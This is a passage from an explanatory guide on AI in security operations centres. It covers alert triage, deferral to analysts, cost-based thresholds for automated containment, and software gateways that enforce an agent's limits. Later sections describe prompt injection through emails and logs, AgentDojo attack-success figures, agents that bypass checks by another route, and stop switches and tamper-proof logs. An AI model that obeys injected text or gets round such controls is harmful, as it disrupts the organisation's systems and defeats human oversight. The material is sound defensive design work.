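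A rule based on the model's confidence works only if the model is well calibrated. For example, about 90 per cent of the verdicts it gives with 90 per cent confidence should be right. Models are sometimes confidently wrong about unfamiliar attacks, so a centre can add a second condition that doesn't depend on confidence, such as letting the AI close alerts of a given type only after analysts have judged at least 50 alerts of that type.

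Each closure needs a recorded reason and the evidence for it. Ndichu and colleagues call for audit logs that nobody can alter and for decision records that investigators can read. When a language model is used, the record should include the log lines it relied on, the searches it ran, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The log lines matter most, because a wrong verdict can come with a plausible reason.

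Suppression rules need an expiry date. A suppression rule hides or closes every alert that matches a pattern, such as port scans from the company's own vulnerability scanner. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression among the habits that tired analysts adopt, and warn that skilled attackers can exploit the blind spots. If the scanner's address later passes to another machine, a permanent rule hides whatever that machine does. A rule that lapses after 90 days unless a named person renews it limits the damage. So does a narrow pattern that specifies the scanner, the type of scan and the hours.

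Finally, the centre should reopen old alerts when new evidence appears. In the Sophos system, most wrongly closed alerts were related to others that reached an analyst, but this helps the analyst investigate the earlier part of the attack only if they can also see the closed alerts. Once somebody confirms that an attacker has used an account, the software could reopen every alert from the past 30 days that involves it. It could do the same for a network address that appears in new threat intelligence. The centre has to keep closed alerts long enough for this. Espionage intrusions in Mandiant's data went undetected for a median of 122 days, so a 30-day archive would have lost the first signs of most of them.

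### Learning to defer

Learning to defer replaces a fixed confidence threshold with a model that learns which cases to pass to a person. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested a version for alerts in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*. Four classifiers first vote on an alert's priority. If an analyst has already judged a matching alert, the system uses that judgement. For the remaining alerts, a second model either accepts the classifiers' priority or defers to the analyst. This model learns by reinforcement, with rewards for good decisions and penalties for bad ones based on the analyst's answers.

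The researchers simulated twelve weeks with an average of 400 alerts an hour and one analyst who had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews. A critical alert took 4.5 minutes to review and a harmless one took one minute. For comparison, they also tested a fixed rule that deferred every alert on which fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed. The table gives the share of critical alerts that received the right priority. For the two deferral methods, it counts only the alerts processed in the time available.

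| Public dataset | Classifiers alone | Fixed rule | Learned deferral | Critical alerts that learned deferral processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 84.1% | 86.4% | 97.7% | 99.7% |
| CICIDS2017 | 62.4% | 60.0% | 100% | 63% |

The perfect score covers only the 348 of 553 critical alerts that the analyst had time to review. The rest kept the classifiers' priority, which was right for about 62 per cent of them. Accuracy over all 553 was about 86 per cent, still a clear improvement. The workload results also differ between the two datasets. Deferrals fell from 16 to 10 an hour on UNSW-NB15 as the model learned, but stayed at 13 on CICIDS2017.

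The simulated analyst was never wrong, because the researchers used the datasets' own labels as the analyst's answers. They acknowledge that real analysts make mistakes, especially under heavy mental load. Ndichu and colleagues put the study in their weakest class of evidence because of the simulated feedback. (They also say that it does not disclose its baselines, though the paper names three.)

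Newer methods are designed to allow for human error. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) bases each deferral partly on the expert's recent results, whereas most earlier methods assume that reliability never changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models an expert whose accuracy first improves with practice and then declines with workload. A SOC using either method would have to decide who handles a doubtful alert when the analyst is tired. Leaving it to the AI is reasonable only if the AI is likely to do better than the tired analyst; otherwise the alert should go to a colleague.

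The number of deferrals does not show whether these rules are safe. *READY or Not* (2026) argues, about AI agents in business generally, that the deferral rate does not measure what happens to the deferred cases. If a model correctly defers 50 alerts an hour to someone who can read 15, the other 35 go unread.

### When analysts' mistakes become training data

Past verdicts make a model more useful to a particular organisation, but they can also lead it to repeat that organisation's mistakes. Suppose a tired analyst dismisses several foreign logins as business travel without checking. This raises the share of harmless verdicts for that alert type, so the AI gives the next foreign login a lower score and closes the alert. No analyst reads it, so the pattern isn't corrected.

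Wrong verdicts from analysts are a weakness of the Sophos system, which takes in new verdicts within five minutes. Turcotte and colleagues traced both incidents it missed to alerts that analysts had labelled wrongly. Such an error could last longer in the system that Jalalvand and colleagues tested, because it stores each verdict for reuse and cannot revise it.

If alerts closed by the AI enter its training data as harmless, the model learns from its own decisions, and earlier closures become evidence for later ones. Sophos prevents this by removing those alerts, which made up about 729,000 of the 1.2 million in one training set. It also sends people some alerts that the system would have closed, to get fresh labels.

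Turcotte and colleagues propose giving more weight to experienced analysts and to verdicts on which several analysts agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if all of them saw the AI's score first, since they may have accepted the same suggestion. A label is independent if it comes from someone who has seen neither the score nor the earlier verdict, or from an event outside triage, such as a customer reporting a break-in, a forensic investigation confirming one, or a test team revealing which alerts it caused. Customers already report many of Sophos's labelling errors, usually in time for the next training run. These corrections can still come too late for the live score, which uses verdicts from the last few days.

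Experts disagree about how easily an attacker could exploit this. Turcotte and colleagues consider the risk low, because the attacker would have to imitate harmless activity consistently and also fool the analysts. Ndichu and colleagues call evasion a critical and underexplored weakness, and found that studies of live alert filters seldom report the usual defences. Attackers may find evasion easier where analysts already dismiss a type of alert out of habit, as with the foreign logins.

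### Laboratory and live results

The survey by Ndichu and colleagues covers research from 2015 to 2026 and analyses 87 core studies. Only nine use evidence from real security operations. Four of those nine come from the survey team, who disclose this and had colleagues without a conflict of interest grade them. None of the 30 studies on merging alerts into incidents has field evidence.

The survey found that deep neural networks had only a limited advantage over ensembles of decision trees for alerts stored as tables of features, except where the order of events or the links between them mattered. It also found that most ranking studies report classification accuracy, which does not measure whether attacks ranked high enough in the queue for anyone to read them.

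Much of the difficulty comes from the data. About two-thirds of the filtering studies use CICIDS2017 or its successor, which contain network traffic records but no alerts. Microsoft's GUIDE dataset has 1.6 million real alerts with triage labels, but it does not record how analysts investigated them. Ndichu and colleagues found no public dataset that includes both analysts' verdicts and investigation records and covers a long enough period to show how alerts change. Only one of the 87 studies tested its method in more than one environment.

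The Sophos paper shows how much results depend on the data. On a synthetic public dataset, the system removed 95 per cent of alerts and missed 9 per cent of the malicious ones. A crude baseline that used only the share of malicious verdicts for each alert type removed as many alerts and missed 12 per cent of the malicious ones. The public dataset has 93 alert types from three detection tools, while Sophos's own data have 4,002 types and had already been filtered several times. Ndichu and colleagues advise treating benchmark results as upper bounds. A centre choosing a product should ask for results on a queue like its own, from a model trained only on alerts older than those in the test.

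## Deciding when AI may start a response

At the conditional autonomy level, where the AI acts alone within set limits, the centre has to decide how likely an attack must be before the AI isolates a computer or disables an account without human review. A short calculation gives a starting point for this threshold.

### The threshold for acting first

Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the extra damage done while the AI waits for approval, and F the cost of disrupting a harmless user or system. Waiting does harm only if the attack is real, so its expected cost is pD. Acting at once does needless harm only if the event is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. (A real attack needs containing either way, so the disruption in that case doesn't count against acting early.) Acting at once is cheaper when

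(1 − p)F < pD

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + D)

The reasoning follows the general rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) that any classifier should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each outcome. The rule for closing alerts had the simpler form c / L because reading an alert costs the same whether or not the attack is real.

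The table works through two cases with invented costs.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
| F, cost of a needless isolation | $500 | $200,000 |
| D, damage while waiting | $20,000 | $300,000 |
| Threshold for acting at once | 2.4% | 40% |
| Expected cost of acting, if p is 10% | $450 | $180,000 |
| Expected cost of waiting, if p is 10% | $2,000 | $30,000 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to D. At a probability of 10 per cent, the AI should therefore isolate the laptop but wait for approval before isolating the server, even though an attack on the server would do fifteen times as much damage.

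At the laptop's threshold of 2.4 per cent, the AI would isolate about 40 harmless laptops for every one under attack. The costs balance, because 40 needless isolations at $500 each come to $20,000, but the staff who lost the use of their computers would probably demand that the system be switched off. Although low, the threshold still rules out many alerts. At a base rate of 0.01 per cent, the detector in the earlier example had a precision below half a per cent, so a single alert from it would not justify isolating even a laptop.

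D also depends on how quickly someone can approve the action. Suppose the $300,000 for the payment server is the damage from an hour's wait and builds up evenly. If an analyst on duty can decide in ten minutes, D falls to $50,000 and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. A centre with staff awake at night therefore has less reason to let AI act first than one that must phone someone at home. Real damage may build up much less evenly, since ransomware can do most of its harm in the first few minutes.

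### Whether the probability is right

The formula works only if p is calibrated. A centre can check this by grouping past alerts by the AI's stated confidence and counting how many in each group were real attacks. If the AI gave 200 alerts a 40 per cent chance of being attacks and only 20 were, the true figure was 10 per cent. Acting on the stated figure would have meant isolating payment servers when waiting would have done much less harm on average.

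Engineers can often correct this without changing the model, by fitting a curve that converts its raw scores into the frequencies seen in past cases. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* did so for two models on a public network dataset, then applied the same kind of threshold to escalating alerts. It treated a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1 per cent. With one of the models, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. But the baseline used uncorrected scores and a threshold of 50 per cent, so the comparison doesn't show how much calibration contributed. The lower threshold alone could account for much of the gain.

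Calibration can also fail when a model moves from the laboratory to a live queue. Suppose engineers calibrate a model on test data in which half the events are attacks, and it gives an alert a 90 per cent chance of being real. In that data, attacks get such a score nine times as often as harmless events do. In a live queue where 50 of 10,000 alerts are attacks, the odds become

9 × 50 / 9,950 = 0.045

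which is a probability of about 4 per cent. That would still justify isolating the laptop, but it is nowhere near enough for the payment server. A centre should therefore calibrate on its own alerts, and check again when the mix of alerts changes.

Large language models add another difficulty, because their stated confidence may reflect little more than their instructions. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the prompt for the model that gives the final verdict reserves confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts directly supported by evidence. This is sensible, but it makes the number a rating of the evidence. A team cannot use 0.8 as p until it has counted how often such verdicts are right.

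### Reviewers' mistakes and guessed costs

The formula assumes that the reviewer always recognises a harmless event, so waiting prevents every needless disruption. If the reviewer instead approves half of the needless isolations, waiting saves only half of F, and the threshold for the payment server falls from 40 to 25 per cent. If the reviewer also rejects some isolations that were needed, the threshold falls further. A centre with careless reviewers could use this to justify more automation, but it would do better to improve the review, since the same people will have to notice and reverse the AI's mistakes.

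F and D are also guesses. If waiting costs $2,000 on the laptop instead of $20,000, its threshold rises from 2.4 to 20 per cent. Halving F lowers the payment server's threshold to 25 per cent, and doubling F raises it to 57 per cent. *Policy-Guided Threat Hunting* (2026) found a similar sensitivity when it compared containment policies trained with different penalties for mistakes. The policy least tolerant of false positives had the highest extra cost compared with perfect decisions, and its results varied widely between periods.

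A threshold based on real losses can still be wrong. In *From Reconnaissance to Response*, Hossain and Calboreanu (2026) base theirs on the 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, a casino company. They set the cost of containment at $15 million and the expected yearly loss at $92.58 million. They multiply that loss by a 73.9 per cent chance that the attacker succeeds, then divide the containment cost by the result to get a threshold of about 22 per cent. But their simulation of the yearly loss already includes the 73.9 per cent chance. Counting it once would give a threshold of about 16 per cent.

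The $15 million is an even bigger uncertainty. Hossain and Calboreanu themselves report that MGM lost more than $100 million after it shut down its servers and core systems by hand, which disrupted reservations, room keys and slot machines. If early containment cost close to that much, their formula would never recommend it. Isolating a few systems early would presumably cost far less, but someone has to estimate how much less.

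### When many actions are wrong at once

Adding up F for each mistake also assumes that the mistakes are separate. Losing one laptop might cost $500 because a colleague can take over the work and the help desk can deal with the call. If the AI isolates all 40 laptops in a customer service team, no colleague can take over and the help desk has 40 calls, so the cost will be well above $20,000. Mistakes tend to happen together because one faulty input can affect every decision that relies on it.

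In April 2025, Microsoft Entra ID, a system that manages accounts and logins, locked some users out of their accounts. In Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), an administrator describes being locked out on 19 April. Entra had classed the account as risky because of "leaked credentials". The audit log showed that a component called MACE Credential Revocation had invalidated the account's existing login tokens at 05:01 UTC. Other organisations reported that several of their accounts had been blocked.

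Microsoft's support staff traced the false alerts to an earlier mistake by the company. They told customers in a statement that Microsoft had discovered on 18 April that it was recording some users' refresh tokens, which keep people logged in, when it should have recorded only information about the tokens. It cancelled those tokens as a precaution, which inadvertently set off alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft said it had no indication of unauthorised access to the tokens.

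Some details remain unclear. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* attributes the problem to a new revocation app, which administrators saw appear in their systems just before the alerts. Microsoft's statement does not mention the app, and it dates the alerts to 20 April, a day after the lockout that the administrator described. Neither the statement nor the two articles name an AI model as the cause, so the case is evidence about automated protection in general and doesn't show an AI misjudging an attack.

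An AI that relied on the same alerts could have made the same mistake, however well calibrated it was. A type of alert may be right 99 per cent of the time for years and then be wrong for every user on one morning. The administrator fixed the single account with a password reset but had to diagnose the problem without help because Microsoft's service status page showed no fault.

### Why organisations add hard limits

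A hard limit applies whatever the values of p, F and D, so it still works when those values are wrong. *Agentic SABRE* (2026), a design for detecting ransomware, adds a hard limit to the score itself. Its system may contain a machine automatically only if the estimated risk is very high and the uncertainty is low. If the estimated risk is 90 per cent but the evidence is thin, the system refers the case to a person. The design uses fixed thresholds rather than a learned boundary because people can read and audit them.

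*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) limits the circumstances in which an agent may act. It adapts an idea from the regulation of self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only in approved conditions. The table shows the paper's example for a company's SOC.

| Limit on | The agent may act alone | The agent may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers outside production, test accounts | Production access roles and services that customers use, which need two approvals |
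| Time | Normal supervised operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations and periods when changes are banned |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data and trade secrets, unless someone has authorised it beforehand |
| Action | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

The limit on time deals with an error that a good detector can easily make. In one of Kang and colleagues' scenarios, an agent sees thousands of files being renamed on an important server, takes this for ransomware and isolates the machine. The renaming was part of an approved migration, and customers lose a service. Under the proposed remedy, the agent would switch from acting to advising whenever information about planned changes is missing or out of date. It would also need two independent signs of ransomware before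 acting, and would lose its authority after repeated false positives on the same kind of critical asset.

Another scenario resembles the Entra lockouts. After maintenance, a clock is slightly wrong, so time-based login codes stop working. The agent misclassifies the burst of failed logins as an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation. Kang and colleagues would remove the agent's power to do this and require both a SOC supervisor and the owner of the identity system to approve any high-impact action on accounts.

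Fixed limits will sometimes block the right action. If ransomware is encrypting a production server, a ban on isolating production machines helps the attacker. *SecODD* therefore allows temporary exceptions, for example when a machine shows severe signs of ransomware and has had a recent integrity check. Each exception brings back some of the judgement the limit was meant to remove, so the centre should define exceptions beforehand and keep them narrow.

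Limits also depend on people classifying actions consistently. *SecODD* lists freezing an account that a critical program uses as an example of a high-impact action. Yet in the migration scenario, the agent freezes such an account while supposedly restricted to reversible actions. Kang and colleagues tested the framework only by reasoning through these two scenarios, and they say its thresholds need calibrating with data from real centres.

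### Starting with a milder action

A centre can also reduce F by having the AI take a less disruptive action first. Dan Brostron of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, quoted by SC Media, recommends reducing a user's privileges, requiring a fresh login or putting a computer into a restricted "risk state" while an analyst investigates. His employer sells this approach, but the reasoning applies to any product. For a suspected attack on passwords, Kang and colleagues list similar options, such as limiting the rate of login attempts or blocking only their source.

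If the 03:12 login was the accounts clerk's, giving a second proof of identity would take her perhaps a minute, whereas disabling her account could delay the payroll. An attacker who has only her password would fail the check. Because a mistaken request does so little harm, the AI can ask for the second proof on fairly weak evidence.

Milder actions usually prevent less damage, and the calculation has to include this. Let f be the cost of the milder action when the event is harmless, and s the share of D that it prevents when the attack is real. It is better than waiting when

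p > f / (f + sD)

Suppose the AI can block remote administrator logins to the payment server and cut the server's connections to unfamiliar addresses without interrupting payments. If this response costs $10,000 when it is unnecessary and prevents 60 per cent of the damage when it is needed, the threshold for starting it is 5.3 per cent.

Full isolation now has to be better than this partial block as well as better than waiting. It costs $190,000 more if the event is harmless and prevents a further $120,000 of damage if the attack is real, so it is worthwhile only above

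190,000 / (190,000 + 120,000) = 61 per cent

The AI should therefore wait when the probability is below about 5 per cent, apply the partial block between 5 and 61 per cent, and isolate the server above that. At 40 per cent, isolating and waiting each have an expected cost of $120,000, while the partial block has an expected cost of $54,000. With a good intermediate option, the centre less often has to choose between two expensive mistakes.

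The value of s is another guess, and some attackers can make it close to zero. At MGM, the attackers phoned the IT help desk and talked their way past the second login check, so asking for a fresh login might not have stopped them. A fresh login also doesn't stop malicious code already on a computer. If the script that started at 03:20 is still running on the clerk's machine, the centre needs to restrict the machine too.

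### How AgentSOC weighs security against disruption

Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, describe an agent that chooses between responses by scoring each one. A language model first proposes several explanations for an alert, and a program checks whether each is possible given the network and the user's permissions. The system then ranks the available actions:

score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

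Containment is how well the action would stop the attack, and business impact is how much the action would disrupt operations. An organisation can weight the two to suit its tolerance for risk. Playbooks with a high expected business impact go to an analyst, and others may run automatically.

Roy and Singh demonstrated the system on one case, which they derived from login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. A finance employee's account requested access to a database server that it had never used before. The system gave these scores:

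| Action | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the employee's computer | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep monitoring | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

The whole process took about half a second, nearly all of it for the language model to run. That is fast enough for containment, but the demonstration provides little evidence about whether the choices are good, because the network was artificial and had 50 nodes, the impact scores came from simple rules of thumb, and the system carried out no real actions.

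The case is also a weak test of the trade-off between security and disruption. Isolating the computer scores better than disabling the account on both containment and business impact, so it ranks higher of the two whatever the weights. Monitoring would rank first only if business impact had more than five times the weight of containment.

A more serious problem is that the score does not include p. The language model gave the most likely attack a confidence of 0.74, but the ranking would have been the same at 0.05. The score could include p by multiplying containment by p and business impact by 1 − p. With the same weights and scores, isolation would then rank above monitoring only when p is above about 0.08.

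The check on explanations can make this worse. It rejected the harmless explanation, a configuration error, because the network model contained no service or task linked to the employee. If such a link existed but was missing from the organisation's records, the system would discard the correct explanation and rank responses to an attack that isn't happening.

### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

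Microsoft Defender, a group of security products, already contains attacks without waiting for human approval, through a feature called automatic attack disruption. The feature combines signals from computers, accounts, email and online applications into a single incident, identifies which assets the attacker controls, and restricts them. The models that support these decisions include decision trees, neural networks and small language models.

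Several of the actions come in milder and stronger forms. Defender can disable an account, or it can "contain" the user, which blocks the account's activity on protected computers but leaves the account enabled in the identity system. It can also isolate a workstation but keep it connected to security services, and customers can exempt other services they need. The isolation is temporary, and security staff can end it early. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports that how Defender contains a critical asset can depend on the machine's role.

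Microsoft says it maintains confidence of 99 per cent or higher for containment actions, based on production data. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, so about one automatic containment in a hundred may be wrong. The figure is the vendor's own, and it doesn't show how many real attacks the system doesn't act on. It is also an average, so some individual cases may be much less certain.

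That is far more cautious than the calculation for the laptop. A threshold of 99 per cent for every case would make sense only if a needless disruption were 99 times as harmful as waiting. But Microsoft cannot know how much harm each would do to every customer, and a faulty detector could isolate computers at many companies at once. Microsoft says it runs new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely, then introduces them gradually.

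Microsoft illustrates the isolation feature with an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20, Defender selected isolation at 09:25:02, and the computer was offline by 09:25:28. The response took 128 seconds from the alerts, including 102 seconds for the decision. Microsoft reports no further malicious activity and no spread to other machines.

This is one successful case that the vendor selected, and the 128 seconds start only at the first alert. Microsoft's timeline has the user opening the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, although another table in the same post gives about 09:23. If the timeline is right, the attacker's code could have been on the computer for up to 55 minutes before Defender isolated it. Even so, few analysts could have read the alerts and approved an isolation in two minutes.

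Customers can limit automated responses, but the names of the settings are easy to misread. Microsoft Defender lets them choose an automation level for each device group. Microsoft says attack disruption can still act without manual approval on devices set to "Semi - require approval for all folders". To stop attack disruption from acting on a payment server, the centre has to set the server's device group to "No automated response". Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* warns that excluding a device group also affects Defender's automated investigations, and advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. Other vendors advertise more direct control. SentinelOne says its customers decide where its AI acts alone and where it stops for approval, according to Help Net Security's *SentinelOne expands security operations automation with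 governed AI*.

Staff can release a contained device or re-enable an account from Microsoft's incident page. The centre's other automation can also reverse a containment by accident. Some organisations run a script that regularly checks whether every current employee has a working account. If Defender disables the clerk's account during a real attack, that script may switch it back on while the attacker still has the password.

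## Enforcing the limits in software

A centre that never wants its AI to isolate the payment server could write that rule into the prompt, the instructions the model receives with each task. The model will usually comply, but nothing forces it to. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that the rule needs a check outside the model that can block the action and record the decision. They still think it is worth training models to follow their instructions, because the check then has fewer bad requests to block.

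Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues tested such a check on customer service tasks for an airline and a shop (*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all with the company's rules in their prompts. A separate program compared each action with a coded version of the same rules. Over four attempts at each task, the program blocked at least one action in 105 of the 492 combinations of task and model.

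Some of those blocks may reflect mistakes in coding the rules. But the agents completed slightly more tasks with the program than without it, partly because a blocked agent was told why and could try again. The average success rate rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the retail ones, although Gemini did slightly worse on the airline tasks. In another test, agents looked up drug labels without the required approval 40 times in 15 runs. With the program active, they never did, and all their final answers were still correct. Neither test involved a SOC, so neither shows how often a containment agent would break its rules.

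### Where the check belongs

The check should sit between the agent's request and the system that carries it out. Surapani and colleagues compare six possible positions and find that all of them trade information about the task against how hard the check is to avoid. Information about the task is available close to the model, but an agent may be able to bypass a check there by reaching the tool through another route. A check inside the EDR server is hard to avoid, but it may have no information beyond a valid account's request to isolate a machine. The paper recommends checks at several points.

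For a SOC, the most important of these controls is a gateway that holds the only credentials the AI could use to isolate a machine. The AI therefore has to send its request through the gateway, and can attach the case number and the evidence.

Surapani and colleagues also describe three weaker arrangements. In the first, somebody approves broad access before the work begins, without knowing which actions the agent will choose. The second limits which tools the agent can use but not what it can do with each, so an agent with an isolation tool could isolate any machine. The third relies on logs, which may help staff investigate why a hospital server was wrongly isolated but cannot prevent the isolation.

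### One request to isolate a server

Suppose at 03:26 the agent on the accounts clerk's case finds the unfamiliar script running on FS-07, a server that holds the firm's shared folders. The agent sends the gateway a form listing the requested action, the machine, the case and the evidence. The gateway then applies the policy below, which uses invented limits. The first line of the check that matches the request determines the outcome.

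```
check(request):
  if the stop switch is on:                              DENY
  if the agent's credential is invalid or expired:       DENY
  if the agent's role does not include this action:      DENY
  if the target is on the protected list:                DENY
  if agents have isolated 5 machines in the past hour:   DENY
  if the target is a server or not in the inventory:     ASK
  if the target is an ordinary workstation:              ALLOW
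  otherwise:                                             DENY

handle(request):
  decision = check(request)
  if decision is ASK and the on-call lead approves within 10 minutes:
      if check(request) is not DENY: decision = ALLOW
  log the request and the decision
  if decision is not ALLOW, or the log entry fails:
      page the on-call team and stop
  set a timer to release the target in 2 hours, unless a person extends it
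  isolate the target
  if the EDR server does not confirm the isolation within 1 minute:
      page the on-call team
```

The order of the lines matters. *Agentao* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, has the same three outcomes and applies some prohibitions before its ordinary rules, so a broad permission further down cannot override those prohibitions.

The gateway first checks the agent's identity. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity and rejecting any agent that is not on a trusted register. If several agents shared one account, staff could not tell from the log which one had isolated FS-07, or shut one out without stopping the others. Credentials that expire after a few minutes also limit how long a thief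 can use them.

A valid credential shows only which agent sent the request, so the gateway next checks the agent's role. Under the principle of least privilege, an account has only the access its task requires. This agent may isolate machines and release those it isolated. Even if it misjudges a case, it cannot disable accounts, delete files or change its own permissions.

FS-07 is not on the protected list, which covers the payment server, the directory servers and the backups. If it were, the gateway would reject the request and page the on-call team, who could still isolate the server from their own accounts. Agents have isolated two machines in the past hour, so the request is also within the cap. The gateway has to count requests one at a time. Otherwise, it could read a count of four for each of ten simultaneous requests and let them all through.

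FS-07 is a server, so the on-call lead has to approve its isolation, which she does at 03:33. Her approval covers only this action on this machine. The gateway then runs the check again, because somebody may have turned on the stop switch or protected FS-07 during those seven minutes. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, warn that a delayed action can run after its approval is no longer valid. The risk is greater if software checks permissions only when the agent starts, since the agent may then act for days on an expired permission. Repeating the check need not slow containment, as the median check took less than a millisecond in one of Palumbo and colleagues' tests with 32 agents running at once.

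The gateway identifies FS-07 by its permanent EDR identifier, because its network address could have passed to another computer since the agent looked it up. It then waits for the EDR server to confirm the isolation. If no confirmation arrives, the gateway pages a person instead of sending the command again. Zhou and Zhang point out that a retry can repeat an action whose outcome is unknown. Here, a late retry could take FS-07 offline again after somebody had released it.

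The timer will reconnect the server at 05:33. The gateway sets it before isolating anything, so that a crash between the two steps cannot leave the server offline indefinitely. The timer has to run outside the agent because the agent may have stopped by then. Automatic release is also risky because the attacker may still be on the machine. The gateway should page the on-call team half an hour before the release. If somebody has confirmed the infection, the gateway should keep the server isolated and page the team again when the time runs out.

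### Separating reading from acting

Attackers can mislead the AI by writing text into the emails and logs it reads. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that current language models enforce no boundary between the instructions and other text in a prompt. He doubts that anyone will fully solve the problem. He recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and passes on the rule that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's.

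A SOC with a single agent could hardly follow that rule. An agent that had read a phishing email could not isolate a computer, because the email's sender has no right to do so. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests separate roles, which it calls Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator. In a SOC, the Reader could open emails and logs but change nothing. The Actuator could request containment, but its only input would be a form with fixed fields for the machine, the action and the case.

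The Reader can still return a wrong conclusion in a valid form. The gateway can reduce this risk by requiring evidence that does not depend on the suspicious text. It could query the EDR server directly to confirm that the script is running on FS-07.

De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026) explain in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* that searches need limits too. In their design, the AI proposes a search and a separate broker decides whether to run it. Every search must have a time range and a maximum number of results, which prevents huge bills and limits the exposure of private data. They advise treating any text that an attacker may have written, such as file names and email subjects, as evidence and never as instructions. They say that isolating devices would need separate rules. They have no results from a working SOC.

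Strict rules about untrusted text can stop an agent from doing much of its work. Palumbo and colleagues measured this on AgentDojo, a public set of office, banking and travel tasks, using the older GPT-4o model.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own prompt-based defence | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| The same, plus a ban on important actions after reading untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
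| The same defence, plus checks on where each action's details came from | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Almost every SOC investigation includes text from outside the organisation, so under the strictest rule the AI could only give advice in most cases. The more selective rule would let it act more often with nearly the same protection.

### Lists and caps

A deny list names what the agent may not touch, and an allow list names what it may use. If somebody forgets to add a new payment server to the deny list, the agent may isolate it, whereas forgetting to add a new containment tool to the allow list only leaves the agent unable to use it. An allow list is therefore usually safer for tools and actions, but it still needs regular review because an old entry may give the agent access it should have lost.

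Some products build their rules from an agent's past behaviour. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) notes that such rules can cover new kinds of attack but lack the guarantees of fixed ones. A centre should therefore keep its protected list fixed and have a person approve every change to it.

In the earlier case of the faulty update, an hourly cap of five would stop the agent after it isolated five of the 40 laptops, and the gateway would page the on-call team. At the laptop costs used earlier, $500 for a needless isolation and $20,000 for a delayed one, holding back the other 35 isolations saves $17,500 if the alerts are false but could cost $700,000 if they are real. The page should therefore list the affected machines and the detection they share, and the on-call lead should be able to raise the cap at once. Servers can have a lower cap, since each wrong isolation affects more people.

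A count is a rough measure of blast radius, because losing one directory server can do more harm than losing five laptops. The gateway can also require a minimum to stay online, such as one of the two DNS servers or 80 per cent of the computers in any team. The 80 per cent minimum would have kept most of the customer service team working in the earlier case of 40 isolated laptops.

### The stop switch and rollback

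A stop switch that blocks new actions by the AI belongs in the gateway. Stopping the main agent is not enough. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent it has delegated work to may continue after the main agent's plan changes, and that actions may still be waiting in a queue. A switch in the gateway blocks all of these actions. Any analyst on duty should be able to turn it on, while turning it off can require a supervisor.

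The switch should leave existing isolations in place, because releasing every machine at once could let an attacker back in. It can have more than one setting, so that staff can stop new containment actions and still let the AI search logs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Several rejected requests in an hour would be a reasonable trigger, since David C says failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack.

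Rollback means returning a system to its earlier state. The gateway should save a firewall rule before changing it, because an engineer who has to rewrite the rule from memory may get it wrong. Staff should also practise rollback. Once a month, they could isolate a test server, reconnect it and check that users can open its shared folders, because somebody may still need to restart a service.

Staff also need to be able to roll back the AI itself to its previous version if a new model or a change to its instructions causes mistakes. This may be impossible when a vendor hosts the model. In its guidance on AI in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate suggests asking vendors whether customers can roll back or isolate the AI without disrupting the product's core security functions.

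### Logs that the agent cannot alter

The gateway should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends requiring a person's approval before any logs are deleted. The safest place for the log is a separate system that accepts new entries but lets no one edit old ones. This protects the log from a faulty agent and from an attacker who has taken over the agent's account.

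For FS-07, the log would contain the request and its evidence, the versions of the model and the policy, the result of each check, the name of the approver, the EDR server's confirmation and the time of release. De La Cruz and colleagues use a similar record to distinguish bad planning by the AI from failed controls and from a poor fit with analysts' work. If the AI had asked to isolate the payment server and the gateway had allowed it, the log would show two faults, and retraining the model would fix only the first. The log should also include rejected requests, because they show what the AI would have done without the gateway.

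### When the AI or the gateway fails

Designers often make software fail safely by having it stop. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that AI agents stop in uncertain situations and pass the case to a person. In a SOC, though, stopping the AI may leave an attack running, so the centre needs another way to respond, as in these examples.

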